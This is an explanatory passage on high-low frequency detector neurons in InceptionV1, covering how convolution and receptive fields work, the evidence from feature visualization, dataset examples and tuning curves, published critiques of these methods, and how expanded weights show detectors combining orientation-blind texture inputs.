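# How early frequency-contrast neurons feed boundary detection in convolutional vision networks

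## What kind of network is this, and what is a spatial-frequency contrast?

High-low frequency detectors are artificial neurons in the early layers of image-recognition networks. Each responds where fine texture on one side of a small window in the image meets smooth or blurred content on the other. A typical case is the outline of a sharply focused hummingbird's head against a blurred garden. The head's small feathers alternate between light and dark every few pixels, while the garden's brightness and colour change little over the same distance. This difference across the outline is the frequency contrast, and it would remain even if the head and garden had the same average brightness and colour.

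*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) reports fifteen such neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and traces their connections forward to neurons that respond to object boundaries. The fifteen neurons formed during training, as an automatic procedure adjusted the network's weights to reduce its errors on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

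### Convolution, channels and the ReLU

InceptionV1 takes in an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, called a filter, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products, plus a constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

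A filter with the weights −1, 0, +1 and a constant of zero fits in four positions on a row of grey pixels with the brightness values 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. It gives 0, 6, 6, 0, responding only at the step from dark to light. If the row is reversed to 8, 8, 8, 2, 2, 2, the sums are 0, −6, −6, 0, and the ReLU turns them into four zeros. The layer needs another filter, with the weights +1, 0, −1, to detect the step from light to dark.

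A layer holds many filters, and the grid of outputs from one filter is a channel. Because the same weights apply at every position, the literature on these circuits treats the whole channel as one neuron. For example, "mixed3a 136" means filter 136 of the layer mixed3a, wherever in the image it responds. A filter has separate weights for each channel of its input. In the first layer of InceptionV1, filters are 7 × 7 pixels and the input has three colour channels, so each neuron has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights.

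### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern repeats per unit of distance. The simplest pattern to have one is a cosine grating, a set of soft parallel stripes whose brightness at distance x across them is

B + A cos(2πfx),

where B is the mean brightness, A the strength of the stripes and f the frequency in cycles per pixel. At f = 1/4 the grating passes from light to dark and back every four pixels, and a window 43 pixels wide holds almost eleven cycles. At f = 1/43 the same window holds a single slow swell. A grating also has an orientation and a phase (where the first light stripe falls), and any patch of an image can be written as a sum of gratings that differ in all these respects. Feathers, grass and small print contain a good deal of high frequency. A clear sky contains little, and so does anything far out of focus, since blur averages neighbouring pixels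 and rapid alternations cancel in the average.

Another row of pixels shows what a frequency contrast looks like in numbers:

2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

The left half alternates as fast as a pixel grid allows, one cycle every two pixels. Blurring it would produce the right half, because each neighbouring pair averages 5. Both halves have the same mean, so a filter that compares their total brightness gives zero. A filter with the weights −1, +2, −1, followed by a ReLU, gives 12, 0, 12, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so it responds only on the textured side. A later layer can add the responses from the left and subtract those from the right.

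A single convolution is not enough to detect a spatial-frequency contrast. Its response to a fine texture depends on exactly where the stripes fall, and swapping the texture's light and dark pixels reverses the sign of the texture's contribution. So the network needs a ReLU between two rounds of filtering. Vision scientists have long used models with this structure for texture, and call them "filter-rectify-filter" models.

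### The first five layers of InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) introduced the architecture, which set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition. The network has about 10,000 neurons, 1,056 of them in the first five layers. The researchers who later studied these early neurons sorted them into families, some of which they regarded as real groupings and others as categories of convenience.

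| Layer | Operation | Neurons | Receptive field, pixels across | Common responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution | 64 | 7 | Gabor patterns, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution, after pooling | 64 | 11 | Complex Gabors, colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 192 | 19 | Lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | Four branches, after pooling | 256 | 27 to 59 | Curves, frequency contrast, small circles |
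| mixed3b | Four branches | 480 | 59 to 91 | Object boundaries, curved shapes, fur |

A Gabor filter is a small piece of cosine grating that fades out towards its rim. It responds to an edge or stripe of one orientation at one place. In conv2d0, these filters usually come in pairs whose weights have reversed signs, like the −1, 0, +1 filter and its opposite above. The layer is messier than the first layers of newer networks, possibly because the training signal reached it only weakly.

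Neurons in conv2d1 combine these pairs. If a neuron adds the rectified outputs of −1, 0, +1 and +1, 0, −1, the example rows that step up and step down both give 0, 6, 6, 0. Without the ReLU, the two outputs would cancel everywhere. The combined neuron, called a complex Gabor neuron, responds to an edge at its preferred orientation whichever side is darker, and still responds if the edge shifts slightly. Neuroscientists call similar cells in the visual cortex complex cells.

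About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 respond most strongly to a single long line. Others respond to tiny curves or corners, and a fair number respond to texture, some to high-frequency patterns and some to low-frequency ones. A handful already respond to different textures on different sides of their window. The high-low frequency detectors appear in mixed3a, together with well-formed curve detectors and neurons that respond to the absence of colour. In mixed3b, some neurons still compare the colour of a centre with its surround, while others respond to crude heads or to the parting of fur. Mixed3b also contains the object boundary detectors, which take frequency contrast as one of several inputs.

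The two "mixed" layers are named for their four parallel branches, which process the same input and stack their output channels side by side. In mixed3a, 64 neurons come from a 1×1 convolution, which looks at one position only. Another 128 come from a 1×1 convolution that reduces the 192 incoming channels to 96, followed by a 3×3 convolution. The 5×5 branch first reduces the input to 16 channels and yields 32 neurons. The last 32 come from max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, followed by a 1×1 convolution. Reducing the channels first saves computation, since a 3×3 filter needs 864 weights for 96 channels but 1,728 for 192. It also means that all 128 neurons of the 3×3 branch draw on the same 96 mixtures of conv2d2 channels. The high-low frequency detectors belong to this branch, so interpreting their weights requires accounting for two steps between conv2d2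 and the detector.

### How much of the image a detector can see

The receptive field of a neuron is the patch of the input image that can affect it at one position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives a formula for its width. The formula starts from 1 and, for each layer on the path, adds (filter width − 1) × (the product of the strides of all earlier layers). A layer's stride is the number of steps its filter moves between one output and the next. The sum for the 3×3 branch of mixed3a is as follows.

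- The first convolution is 7 wide with stride 2. It adds 6, which makes 7 pixels.
- Max-pooling, 3 wide with stride 2, adds 2 × 2 = 4, which makes 11.
- The 1×1 convolution of conv2d1 adds nothing.
- The 3×3 convolution of conv2d2 adds 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 19.
- A further max-pooling, 3 wide with stride 2, adds 2 × 4 = 8, which makes 27.
- The 1×1 squeeze adds nothing, and the final 3×3 convolution adds 2 × 8 = 16, which makes 43.

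A high-low frequency detector therefore takes input from a square at most 43 pixels wide, about a fifth of the width of the input image and under 4% of its area. Neighbouring positions of the same detector are 8 pixels apart, so their windows overlap heavily. The same calculation gives a width of 59 pixels for the 5×5 branch.

The window is probably smaller in practice, because pixels near the centre can influence the neuron along many more paths than pixels at the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre in roughly a bell curve that fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Unless a hummingbird is very small in the picture, a window this size covers only a piece of its outline, with some feather on one side and some garden on the other.

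### Edges, frequency contrasts and boundaries

That outline may be a brightness edge, a frequency contrast, an object boundary, or all three at once. A brightness edge is an abrupt change in how light the pixels are, and a frequency contrast is a change in how rapidly brightness alternates across the image. *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries* (Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, 2004) defines a boundary as "a change in pixel ownership from one object or surface to another". Edges and frequency contrasts are properties of the pixels, but a boundary is a property of the scene, so a network that receives only pixels has to infer it.

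A brightness edge, a frequency contrast and an object boundary can each occur without the others. A shadow across a plain wall produces a brightness edge, but the wall and its texture continue unchanged on both sides. A panel of fine dots printed beside an even grey of the same average brightness, on one sheet of paper, produces a frequency contrast without an object boundary. Each dot has its own edge, but there is no brightness edge at the scale of the panel. Where one blank white sheet lies on another under flat light, there is an object boundary, but the pixels barely change across it.

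Schubert and colleagues found natural examples of frequency change without an object boundary among the images that excited one detector. These were the text of a watermark and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. The watermark is the better example because metal and screen are different surfaces, so under the 2004 definition a boundary runs between them even if both belong to one object.

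These cases matter because brightness alone is a poor guide to boundaries. Martin and colleagues note that the Canny detector, a standard edge-finding program, marks edges throughout textured regions where no boundary exists and misses the border between two textures of similar brightness. They trained a classifier on outlines that people had drawn by hand, and concluded that detecting boundaries in natural images requires treating texture explicitly. They also found that a simple linear model was adequate for combining brightness, colour and texture. This makes it more plausible that a convolutional network could contain a boundary detector, because each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs before the ReLU.

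A later experiment suggests how much information a small window holds. In *Distinguishing shadows from surface boundaries using local achromatic cues*, DiMattina, Burnham and colleagues (2022) cut grey patches of 40 by 40 pixels from photographs, each centred on either a shadow edge or a surface boundary. Both the strongest and the weakest edges were more likely to be boundaries than shadows. A classifier using two measures of contrast distinguished the two kinds with nearly 70% accuracy. A bank of Gabor filters reached nearly 80%, and a filter-rectify-filter network, which was more sensitive to differences in texture, exceeded 80%. The best human observers scored about as well as these models. The patches are close in size to a detector's 43-pixel window in InceptionV1, but this is only a loose comparison because the photographs were 786 pixels wide, so each patch covered a much smaller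 share of the scene.

The polarity of a frequency contrast, meaning which side of the window holds the high frequency, is also not enough to determine which side is the object or which side is nearer. In the hummingbird photograph the sharp side is nearer, but in a photograph taken through a wire fence the blurred side can be nearer. *Vagueness and volume*, a study of depth perception in pictures, cites earlier experiments in which viewers saw a blurred region as farther away than a sharp one when the contour between them was sharp, and as nearer when the contour was blurred.

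### The Circuits project and its three claims

High-low frequency detectors were found during the Circuits project, a series of articles by Chris Olah and others, most of them then at OpenAI. The online journal Distill published the series from March 2020 to April 2021 and described the plan as going through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, trying to understand each one and its connections. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay, gave the first description of the detectors and made three claims that it called speculative.

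Olah and colleagues claim that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Often it is a single neuron, but the definition is broader because some neurons respond to several unrelated things; one in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Their second claim is that the weights between features form computations that people can also understand. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, though they called their own evidence for this anecdotal. Which directions to study also remains an open question, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined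 the network's early layers using sparse autoencoders, models that search for useful directions automatically.

Claims this broad need to be examined on a small scale first, and the early layers are practical for this. Only a few layers of weights separate a neuron in mixed3a from the pixels, there are not many neurons to keep track of, and test images are easy to make. *Curve Detectors*, another article in the series, similarly argued for studying curves because they are a modest step beyond Gabor filters, which nearly everyone accepts, and because artificial curves are simple to generate. Much the same is true of frequency contrasts, which need only two gratings side by side. Claims about a small circuit can also be refuted, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when a weight changes.

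Frequency-contrast neurons were also attractive to study because researchers had not expected to find them. Researchers had expected curve detectors, and so might have been too quick to recognise them. The frequency-contrast neurons initially confused Olah and colleagues and only later seemed simple. Explaining them would show that the method could do more than confirm what people already believed about vision. They were still an easy case, because roughly nine-tenths of the network's neurons lie deeper, where a circuit has more layers behind it and the right test images are harder to draw.

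## How do we know what these neurons respond to?

A neuron that fires along the hummingbird's outline may be responding to fine texture beside smooth content, to a near object in front of a distant one, or simply to one colour beside another. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* supports the first possibility with three kinds of behavioural evidence: images synthesised to excite the neurons, photographs that excite them strongly, and artificial patterns whose frequencies the researchers set by hand.

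### Images grown from noise

Feature visualization is a search for an image that makes a neuron respond as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the method that the Circuits articles rely on. In outline, it looks for the image

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ],

where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for images with an implausible structure, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The activation may be the value at one position or the average over the whole channel. The search starts from random noise. At each step it calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it. The images in the 2017 article took 2,560 such steps.

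The penalty stands for several measures, together called regularisation, that keep the search away from useless answers. Without regularisation, the search mostly produces noise and meaningless fine patterns that happen to excite the network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert suspect that pooling and convolutions with a stride above 1 help to produce these patterns. To suppress them, they shifted, rescaled and rotated the image slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns that still excite the network after small changes could grow. They also had the search adjust the strengths of waves spanning the whole image instead of single pixels, scaled so that high frequencies grow more slowly.

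The regularisation makes every visualization smoother, so a smooth region is weak evidence that the neuron responds to smoothness. But it affects both sides of the image equally, so if fine texture appears on the left and not on the right, the neuron must be responsible for the difference. The visualizations of the detectors in mixed3a all have this asymmetry, in directions that vary from neuron to neuron. They are less useful for estimating which frequencies excite a detector most, because the regularisation also changes the frequencies in the image.

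Schubert and colleagues argue that every pixel that differs from the initial noise changed because the change made the neuron fire more strongly, and that this "establishes a causal link". This is nearly right, but the regularisation also influences which pixels change. The link also holds only for the synthesised image, so the same pattern may not explain why the neuron fires in photographs.

A single visualization can mislead by showing just one of several things that excite a neuron. The 2017 article therefore synthesises a batch of images together and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for differing from one another. For each image it calculates a table of numbers called a Gram matrix,

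G_ij = Σ r_i(p) r_j(p),

where r_i(p) is the response of channel i at position p and the sum runs over all positions. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these matrices, added up over all pairs of images. The search maximises this term together with the activation.

Suppose one channel responds to fine stripes and another to smooth areas, and an image has just two positions. If the stripes are on the left, the first channel might give 3 on the left and 0 on the right, and the second 0 and 2. The Gram matrix then has 9 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Swapping the two halves of the image doesn't change the matrix, because summing over positions discards location. So with channels like these, the term rewards a change of texture but not of layout.

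The batch for mixed3a 136 is therefore evidence that the neuron responds to frequency contrast. The search rewarded differences in texture and could have dropped the contrast if some other pattern excited the neuron as much, but Schubert and colleagues found the contrast in every image. The search gave little reward for reversing the layout, so the batch alone does not establish that the neuron's response depends on polarity.

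The diversity term has corrected wrong descriptions of other neurons. An ordinary visualization of mixed4a 143, from a later layer, contains eyes and downward curves, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they shared only a fur-like texture. The photographs that excited the neuron were consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. For another neuron, mixed4e 55, the batch contained cats, foxes and cars. The method can therefore reveal both a description that is too narrow and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

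Feature visualization can also find variation in the images that activate a neuron in an early layer. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for batches of images that strongly activated units in VGG-19, an image classifier, but differed from one another. Some early units responded almost equally whatever the phase of the pattern.

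A batch still shows only the patterns that excite a neuron most, so a pattern that excites mixed3a 136 half as much as the best one would never appear in it. Optimizing the images to differ from one another can also introduce details unrelated to the neuron, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge. In the batch for mixed3a 136, other patterns formed along the line between the two textures. Schubert and colleagues discounted them as probably lying outside the effective receptive field, which is a plausible estimate but was not measured.

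### Photographs that excite mixed3a 136

The second method uses real images instead of synthesized ones. Schubert and colleagues ran ImageNet training photographs through the network and cut out the patches where mixed3a 136 responded most. Many show a sharply focused, textured object against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone, a hummingbird's head feathers, or the small rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others show a music player's brushed metal or a watermark.

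The variety of these photographic patches is evidence that the neuron does not need green or magenta, the only colours on the textured side of the synthesised images. Schubert and colleagues suggest that these colours appear because the group of earlier neurons that supplies the high-frequency input also responds slightly to bright green and magenta.

Many properties occur together in photographs, which can make it hard to tell which one a neuron responds to. Photographers usually focus on their subject, so in ImageNet the sharp side of a frequency contrast will tend to be the object and the smooth side the background. If every top patch had followed this pattern, nobody could tell from the patches whether the neuron responded to the frequencies or to the object's boundary. The watermark breaks the pattern because no object in the scene ends at its letters. A strong response therefore does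 not require an object boundary, and Schubert and colleagues conclude that these neurons are not boundary detectors.

Fully separating frequency contrast from boundaries would also require showing that the neuron does not respond to a boundary without a frequency contrast, like the one between the two white sheets. A list of top patches cannot show this, because it includes only patches that activate the neuron strongly. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million images, and mixed3a applies each filter at 28 × 28 positions, so each neuron produces about a billion responses over the whole set. A list of the ten highest would include only one in a hundred million. It would show what the strongest responses have in common, but not what the neuron responds to moderately, and moderate responses make up most of its output.

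Entezari and Bair (2019) studied AlexNet, an older image classifier, in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, which they posted three months before the Circuits series began. For each unit in AlexNet's second layer, they searched about 36 million patches of photographs for the ten that excited it most and the ten that suppressed it most. They could measure suppression because a unit's output can be negative before the ReLU. The patches that excited unit 41 all had a blurred or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and the patches that suppressed it had the reverse arrangement, which is direct evidence of polarity.

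The patches that excited unit 41 also tended to be lighter on the blurred side, while those that suppressed it tended to be darker there. Entezari and Bair note that brightness may therefore contribute to the response. The patches published for mixed3a 136 include only those that excited it most, so the same comparison isn't possible for that unit.

### Patterns with a controlled contrast

Artificial patterns make it possible to vary one property while holding others fixed. Neuroscientists have long used them to plot tuning curves, and Schubert and colleagues did the same for the detectors. Their images have a high-frequency pattern on one side of a line and a low-frequency pattern on the other. In a simplified version, the brightness at distance d from the line is

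B + A cos(2πf₁d) on one side and B + A cos(2πf₂d) on the other.

The researchers rotated the line through a full turn and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Varying the ratio guards against a result that holds for only one pair of frequencies.

Different kinds of neuron would give different curves. A neuron that responds to fine texture anywhere in its window would respond about equally at every angle. One that responds to any change of frequency across a vertical line, whichever side is finer, would have two peaks 180 degrees apart, because rotating the pattern that far just swaps the sides. A neuron sensitive to which side is finer would have one peak. Unlike the other two methods, this one includes stimuli that ought to produce little response, so the results could have contradicted the proposed description.

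Each of the fifteen neurons responded clearly to a limited range of orientations, and together their ranges covered all 360 degrees. Schubert and colleagues call the family rotationally equivariant, meaning that when the image turns, the response passes from one neuron to another. If evenly spaced, the neurons would be 24 degrees apart, but the spacing need not be even. A family of line detectors would need to cover only 180 degrees, since a line looks the same after half a turn.

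The fifteen make up about 6% of the 256 neurons in mixed3a. The count depends partly on judgement, because the researchers sorted the layer into families themselves. The count excludes at least four similar neurons in mixed4a that work at a larger scale. Entezari and Bair made the same kind of judgement in AlexNet, classing 36 of the layer's 256 units as primarily selective for a boundary between sharp and blurred content and another 16 as secondarily selective for it.

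Their study also shows how easily tests with artificial stimuli can miss such neurons. They began with 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur, or 2,534 images, and looked for units that responded best to a moderate blur. Seven units met their strict criterion, but only one was selective for a blur boundary. They found the rest of the 36 mainly by looking through the natural patches for every unit. The artificial shapes worked poorly because blurring a whole shape improves the match on one side of such a unit's window and worsens it on the other.

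Tests with ordinary gratings have a similar limitation. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (Tariq, Tursun and colleagues, 2018) measured how the average activation of channels in several classifiers changed with a grating's frequency and, separately, with its orientation. These measurements can describe a channel that responds to one frequency at a time, but a frequency-contrast detector needs two at once, so a test with one grating would miss what distinguishes it.

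Schubert and colleagues' stimuli avoid that problem because the researchers already knew what to look for. But every image is a frequency contrast, so the curves cannot show whether the neurons also respond strongly to a coloured edge or a corner. They may not rule out a response to brightness either. A slow wave whose period is much longer than the detector's 43-pixel window is almost uniform within it, and can be lighter or darker than the average of the texture beside it. The pattern then contains a brightness edge as well as a frequency contrast. Varying the phase of the slow wave would separate the two, but the published stimuli vary only in orientation and frequency ratio.

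### Do synthesised images help people predict a neuron's behaviour?

Feature visualization has attracted the most criticism of the three methods. Some of it comes from experiments on people, since an image that explains a neuron ought to help someone predict its responses. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1 with the 2017 method. Participants saw nine images that excited a neuron strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time when the reference images were synthesised and 92% when they were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also answered nearly four seconds faster with photographs.

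The synthesised images activated the neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs, so an image can excite a neuron far more and still be a worse guide to what it responds to. Mixed3a was one of two layers that seemed slightly harder for participants. For one neuron in the same branch as the detectors, the difference between horizontal and vertical stripes was obvious in the photographs but unclear in the synthesised images. Even so, seven of ten people answered correctly with the synthesised images, compared with eight with the photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose most of their neurons at random, so the results are evidence about the method, not about the fifteen detectors.

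*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthesised images help people understand what causes a neuron to respond. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covered in a different place, and chose the one they thought would excite the neuron more. They were right 68% of the time with synthesised images as a reference, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Always choosing the copy that left the more varied part of the photograph visible was right 63% of the time. The test is coarse for early layers because the square was 90 pixels wide, about twice the width of a detector's window. Still, the results weaken the claim that synthesised images give people an insight into causes that photographs don't.

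Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the choice between two photographs to nine models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found a flaw in the task by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which carry almost no information about it. People's scores should have fallen to 50%, but for the network ResNet-50 they were still 60%, apparently because people worked out what the neuron does not respond to. The absolute scores in the earlier studies are therefore probably too high. The flaw is less likely to explain the advantage of photographs, because Borowski and colleagues also found that advantage when they showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones (73% against about 65%).

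*VITAL* (2025) introduced a form of feature visualization that outperformed existing ones in a study with 58 volunteers. Colin and colleagues now show people synthesised images and photographs together, with heatmaps, instead of comparing the two. They then ask people to click where a feature will fire in a new photograph or to describe it in words. They tested six more recent models and not InceptionV1, but they found that people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model on which their clicks were least accurate. So a description that feels right, such as "fine on one side and smooth on the other", still needs a test that it could fail. Clicking would be a good test for mixed3a 136, because the right answer is the line where the texture changes, not the textured object.

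### Can a visualization be wrong?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a neuron's visualization can misrepresent what the neuron responds to. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from visualizations in progress. For photographs, the altered neurons behaved as before, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. During visualization, the neurons passed on a different response, so the researchers could make a neuron's visualization show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. With a second technique, they made all 512 neurons of a layer in ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

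The demonstration proves that a neuron's visualization can misrepresent what the neuron responds to in photographs. Nobody has suggested that someone tampered with InceptionV1 in this way, but the same mismatch might occur in an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues checked the last layer of unaltered InceptionV1, where each neuron stands for a known class. They compared how a visualization of a class and photographs of the same class activated the earlier layers. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those from photographs of unrelated classes.

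This is serious evidence against taking visualizations of whole classes at face value, but it bears less directly on mixed3a. A class visualization passes through every layer, and there are many routes to a high final score. A detector in mixed3a has few layers before it, which leaves less room for a visualization and a photograph to activate it by different routes. They still could, and a similar check on conv2d2, the layer that feeds the detectors, would settle whether they do.

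Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose that someone knows the images at which a neuron's response f is highest and lowest, and both values, and uses them to predict its response to every other image. For any method of prediction D there is another function f′ with the same extremes for which the worst error is at least

(f′max − f′min) / 2.

Knowing which images excite a neuron most and least doesn't let us predict its response to other images any better than guessing the midpoint every time. This is true of piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks compute, and even of functions that only increase. For example, two neurons might both respond more strongly as frequency contrast grows, but one fires at the slightest contrast and the other only when the contrast is almost at its maximum. The same images excite them most and least, but they respond differently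 to most photographs.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not imply that trained neurons usually differ this much from what their visualizations suggest. It also assumes that the extremes are the only evidence, and tuning curves supply the missing evidence by measuring responses away from the peak. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and advise combining them with photographs, though they add that a determined adversary can manipulate the choice of top photographs too.

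### How independent are the three methods?

The natural reply to these criticisms is that three methods, not visualizations alone, support the same description of the detectors. Their agreement is weaker evidence if all three could be wrong for the same reason.

| Method | Images | Responses examined | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Synthesised | Usually far above those to photographs | Regularisation |
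| Dataset examples | Photographs | The highest to photographs | Properties that occur together in photographs |
| Tuning curves | Hand-made patterns | From weak to strong | The choice of patterns |

The three methods have largely separate sources of error. Regularisation doesn't affect which photographs excite a neuron most, and photographers' habits don't determine how its response changes when someone rotates a grating. If the detectors responded to something else, three unrelated faults would have to imitate a frequency contrast and give each neuron a consistent direction, which is unlikely. It is even less likely because Entezari and Bair, who started from a question about blur in the visual cortex of monkeys, found the same kind of neuron using different stimuli and a different way of visualizing responses.

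The methods are also less independent because the same researchers applied all three and designed the gratings after forming the hypothesis. The published patches and the diverse batch concern mixed3a 136, so for most of the other fourteen neurons the behavioural evidence consists of ordinary visualizations and tuning curves, both of which use artificial images. None of the three methods tests how a detector responds to ordinary photographs at ordinary strengths.

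The evidence is strong that a frequency contrast in the right direction is enough to excite these neurons, but weaker that little else excites them. Researchers could test this directly by taking image patches from every level of a detector's activation, measuring the frequency contrast in each with a separate program, and calculating how much of the response the contrast explains when brightness and colour are held equal. *Feature Visualization* pointed out in 2017 that photographs can cover a neuron's whole range of activation in this way.

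## How does the network build a frequency-contrast detector?

InceptionV1's weights are public, so we can also study what a detector does by identifying its inputs and seeing how it combines them. Each of the fifteen neurons in mixed3a responds best to a frequency contrast at a particular angle. The weights should show whether some neurons in conv2d2 already prefer contrasts at that angle or the preference first appears in mixed3a.

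### Two candidate designs

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* considers two possible designs. In the first, conv2d2 already contains neurons that respond to a change from fine to smooth in a given direction, and mixed3a neurons refine their output. At the extreme, a detector would just copy one earlier neuron. This design is called "equivariant→equivariant" because the inputs and outputs both come in rotated versions. In the second design, "invariant→equivariant", the inputs are texture detectors that respond the same way regardless of direction. A mixed3a neuron then gets its direction from where in its window it adds these inputs and where it subtracts them.

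The designs would leave different traces in the weights. Let W[k, c, d] be the weight from channel c in the earlier layer to detector k, at an offset d from the centre of the filter. Suppose that a rotation R of the image turns the preferred pattern of detector k into that of detector k′. If the inputs are orientation-blind, then

W[k′, c, Rd] = W[k, c, d],

so both detectors use the same channels and only the spatial pattern of the weights turns. If the inputs already have an orientation, then

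W[k′, c′, Rd] = W[k, c, d],

where c′ is the rotated counterpart of c, so the two detectors use different channels.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows that InceptionV1 contains circuits of both kinds. Its example of oriented inputs is a set of large curve detectors. Each large detector receives excitation from an early curve detector with the same orientation and inhibition from one with the opposite orientation, so the main inputs differ from one large detector to the next. The equations hold only approximately, because the architecture doesn't force the network to learn exact rotated copies.

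### Expanded weights

No single array in the network contains the weights from conv2d2 to a detector, because the signal passes through max-pooling, the 1×1 squeeze to 96 mixtures and then the 3×3 convolution. If x_c(p) is the pooled response of channel c at position p, mixture m and detector k compute

u_m(p) = ReLU( a_m + Σ_c A[m, c] x_c(p) )

y_k(p) = ReLU( b_k + Σ_m Σ_d B[k, m, d] u_m(p + d) ),

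where a_m and b_k are constants and d runs over the nine positions of the 3×3 filter. Without the first ReLU, the two sums merge into one, with the weights

W[k, c, d] = Σ_m B[k, m, d] A[m, c].

These are the expanded weights, nine for each channel of conv2d2.

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) describes how the Circuits researchers usually obtain such weights. They remove each non-linear operation or replace it with the closest linear one, as max-pooling requires, and then calculate how fast the output changes with each input. They skip the mixtures because neurons in a layer that compresses so much information tend to respond to several unrelated things.

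Ignoring the ReLU can hide a real connection. For example, if one mixture computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and a detector adds the two, the expanded weight of each input is 1 − 1 = 0, as if the detector had no connection to either. With the ReLU, the detector receives |x₁ − x₂| and responds to any difference between the inputs. Ignoring the ReLU can also overstate a connection, because a mixture that is almost never active can still contribute a large expanded weight.

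Voss and colleagues give a real example from the next layer, where the boundary detector mixed3b 345 takes input from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities. The neuron conv2d2 89 strongly influences these detectors, but its effects through the two polarities have opposite signs, so they largely cancel in the expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to mixed3b 345.

Schubert and colleagues concede that removing the non-linearities does not approximate the network's behavior very well. They defend it because it shows how an intermediate neuron would have affected the later one if it had been active.

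The approximation is probably better than this suggests for the step from conv2d2 to mixed3a. The outputs of conv2d2 have already passed through several ReLUs, which provide the rectification that makes a texture measurable. The expanded weights leave out only the pooling and one more ReLU. Expanding the weights all the way back to the pixels would produce a single linear filter, which would no longer capture the comparison of textures.

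### The same inputs in different arrangements

Schubert and colleagues first looked at mixed3a 110. Most of its weights from conv2d2 fall into two groups. Neurons in one group excite the detector from the left side of its window and inhibit it from the right, and neurons in the other group do the opposite.

The researchers then compared the first detector with mixed3a 136 and mixed3a 112, using eight conv2d2 neurons that have some of the strongest weights to the detectors (numbers 119, 102, 123, 90, 89, 163, 98 and 188). For all three detectors, the eight neurons split into the same two groups, one responding to textures of generally high frequency and the other to textures of generally low frequency. The detectors differ in where the positive and negative weights lie.

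The second design would produce this pattern. Under the first design, detectors facing different directions should have different neurons among their strongest inputs. The published comparison covers only three detectors, but Schubert and colleagues report that the same two groups appear across the whole family.

The 3×3 filter compares overlapping patches of the image. Each pooled value depends on a patch up to 27 pixels wide, and neighbouring values are 8 pixels apart. The patches for the filter's left and right columns are therefore centred 16 pixels apart and overlap by up to 11 pixels. If the boundary between two textures runs down the middle of the window, about a fifth of the left-hand patch lies to the right of it. The effective overlap is probably smaller.

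Within each column, the weights roughly follow the pattern 1, 2, 1, which reminded Schubert and colleagues of the Sobel filter. This is a standard tool for finding edges, with the weights

−1 0 +1

−2 0 +2

−1 0 +1.

A Sobel filter applied to an image's brightness values finds where the brightness changes from left to right. The same filter would find where the texture changes if it were applied to a map of how much fine texture each place contains. The detectors do something close to this with two maps, one for each group of neurons.

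### Factorising the weights

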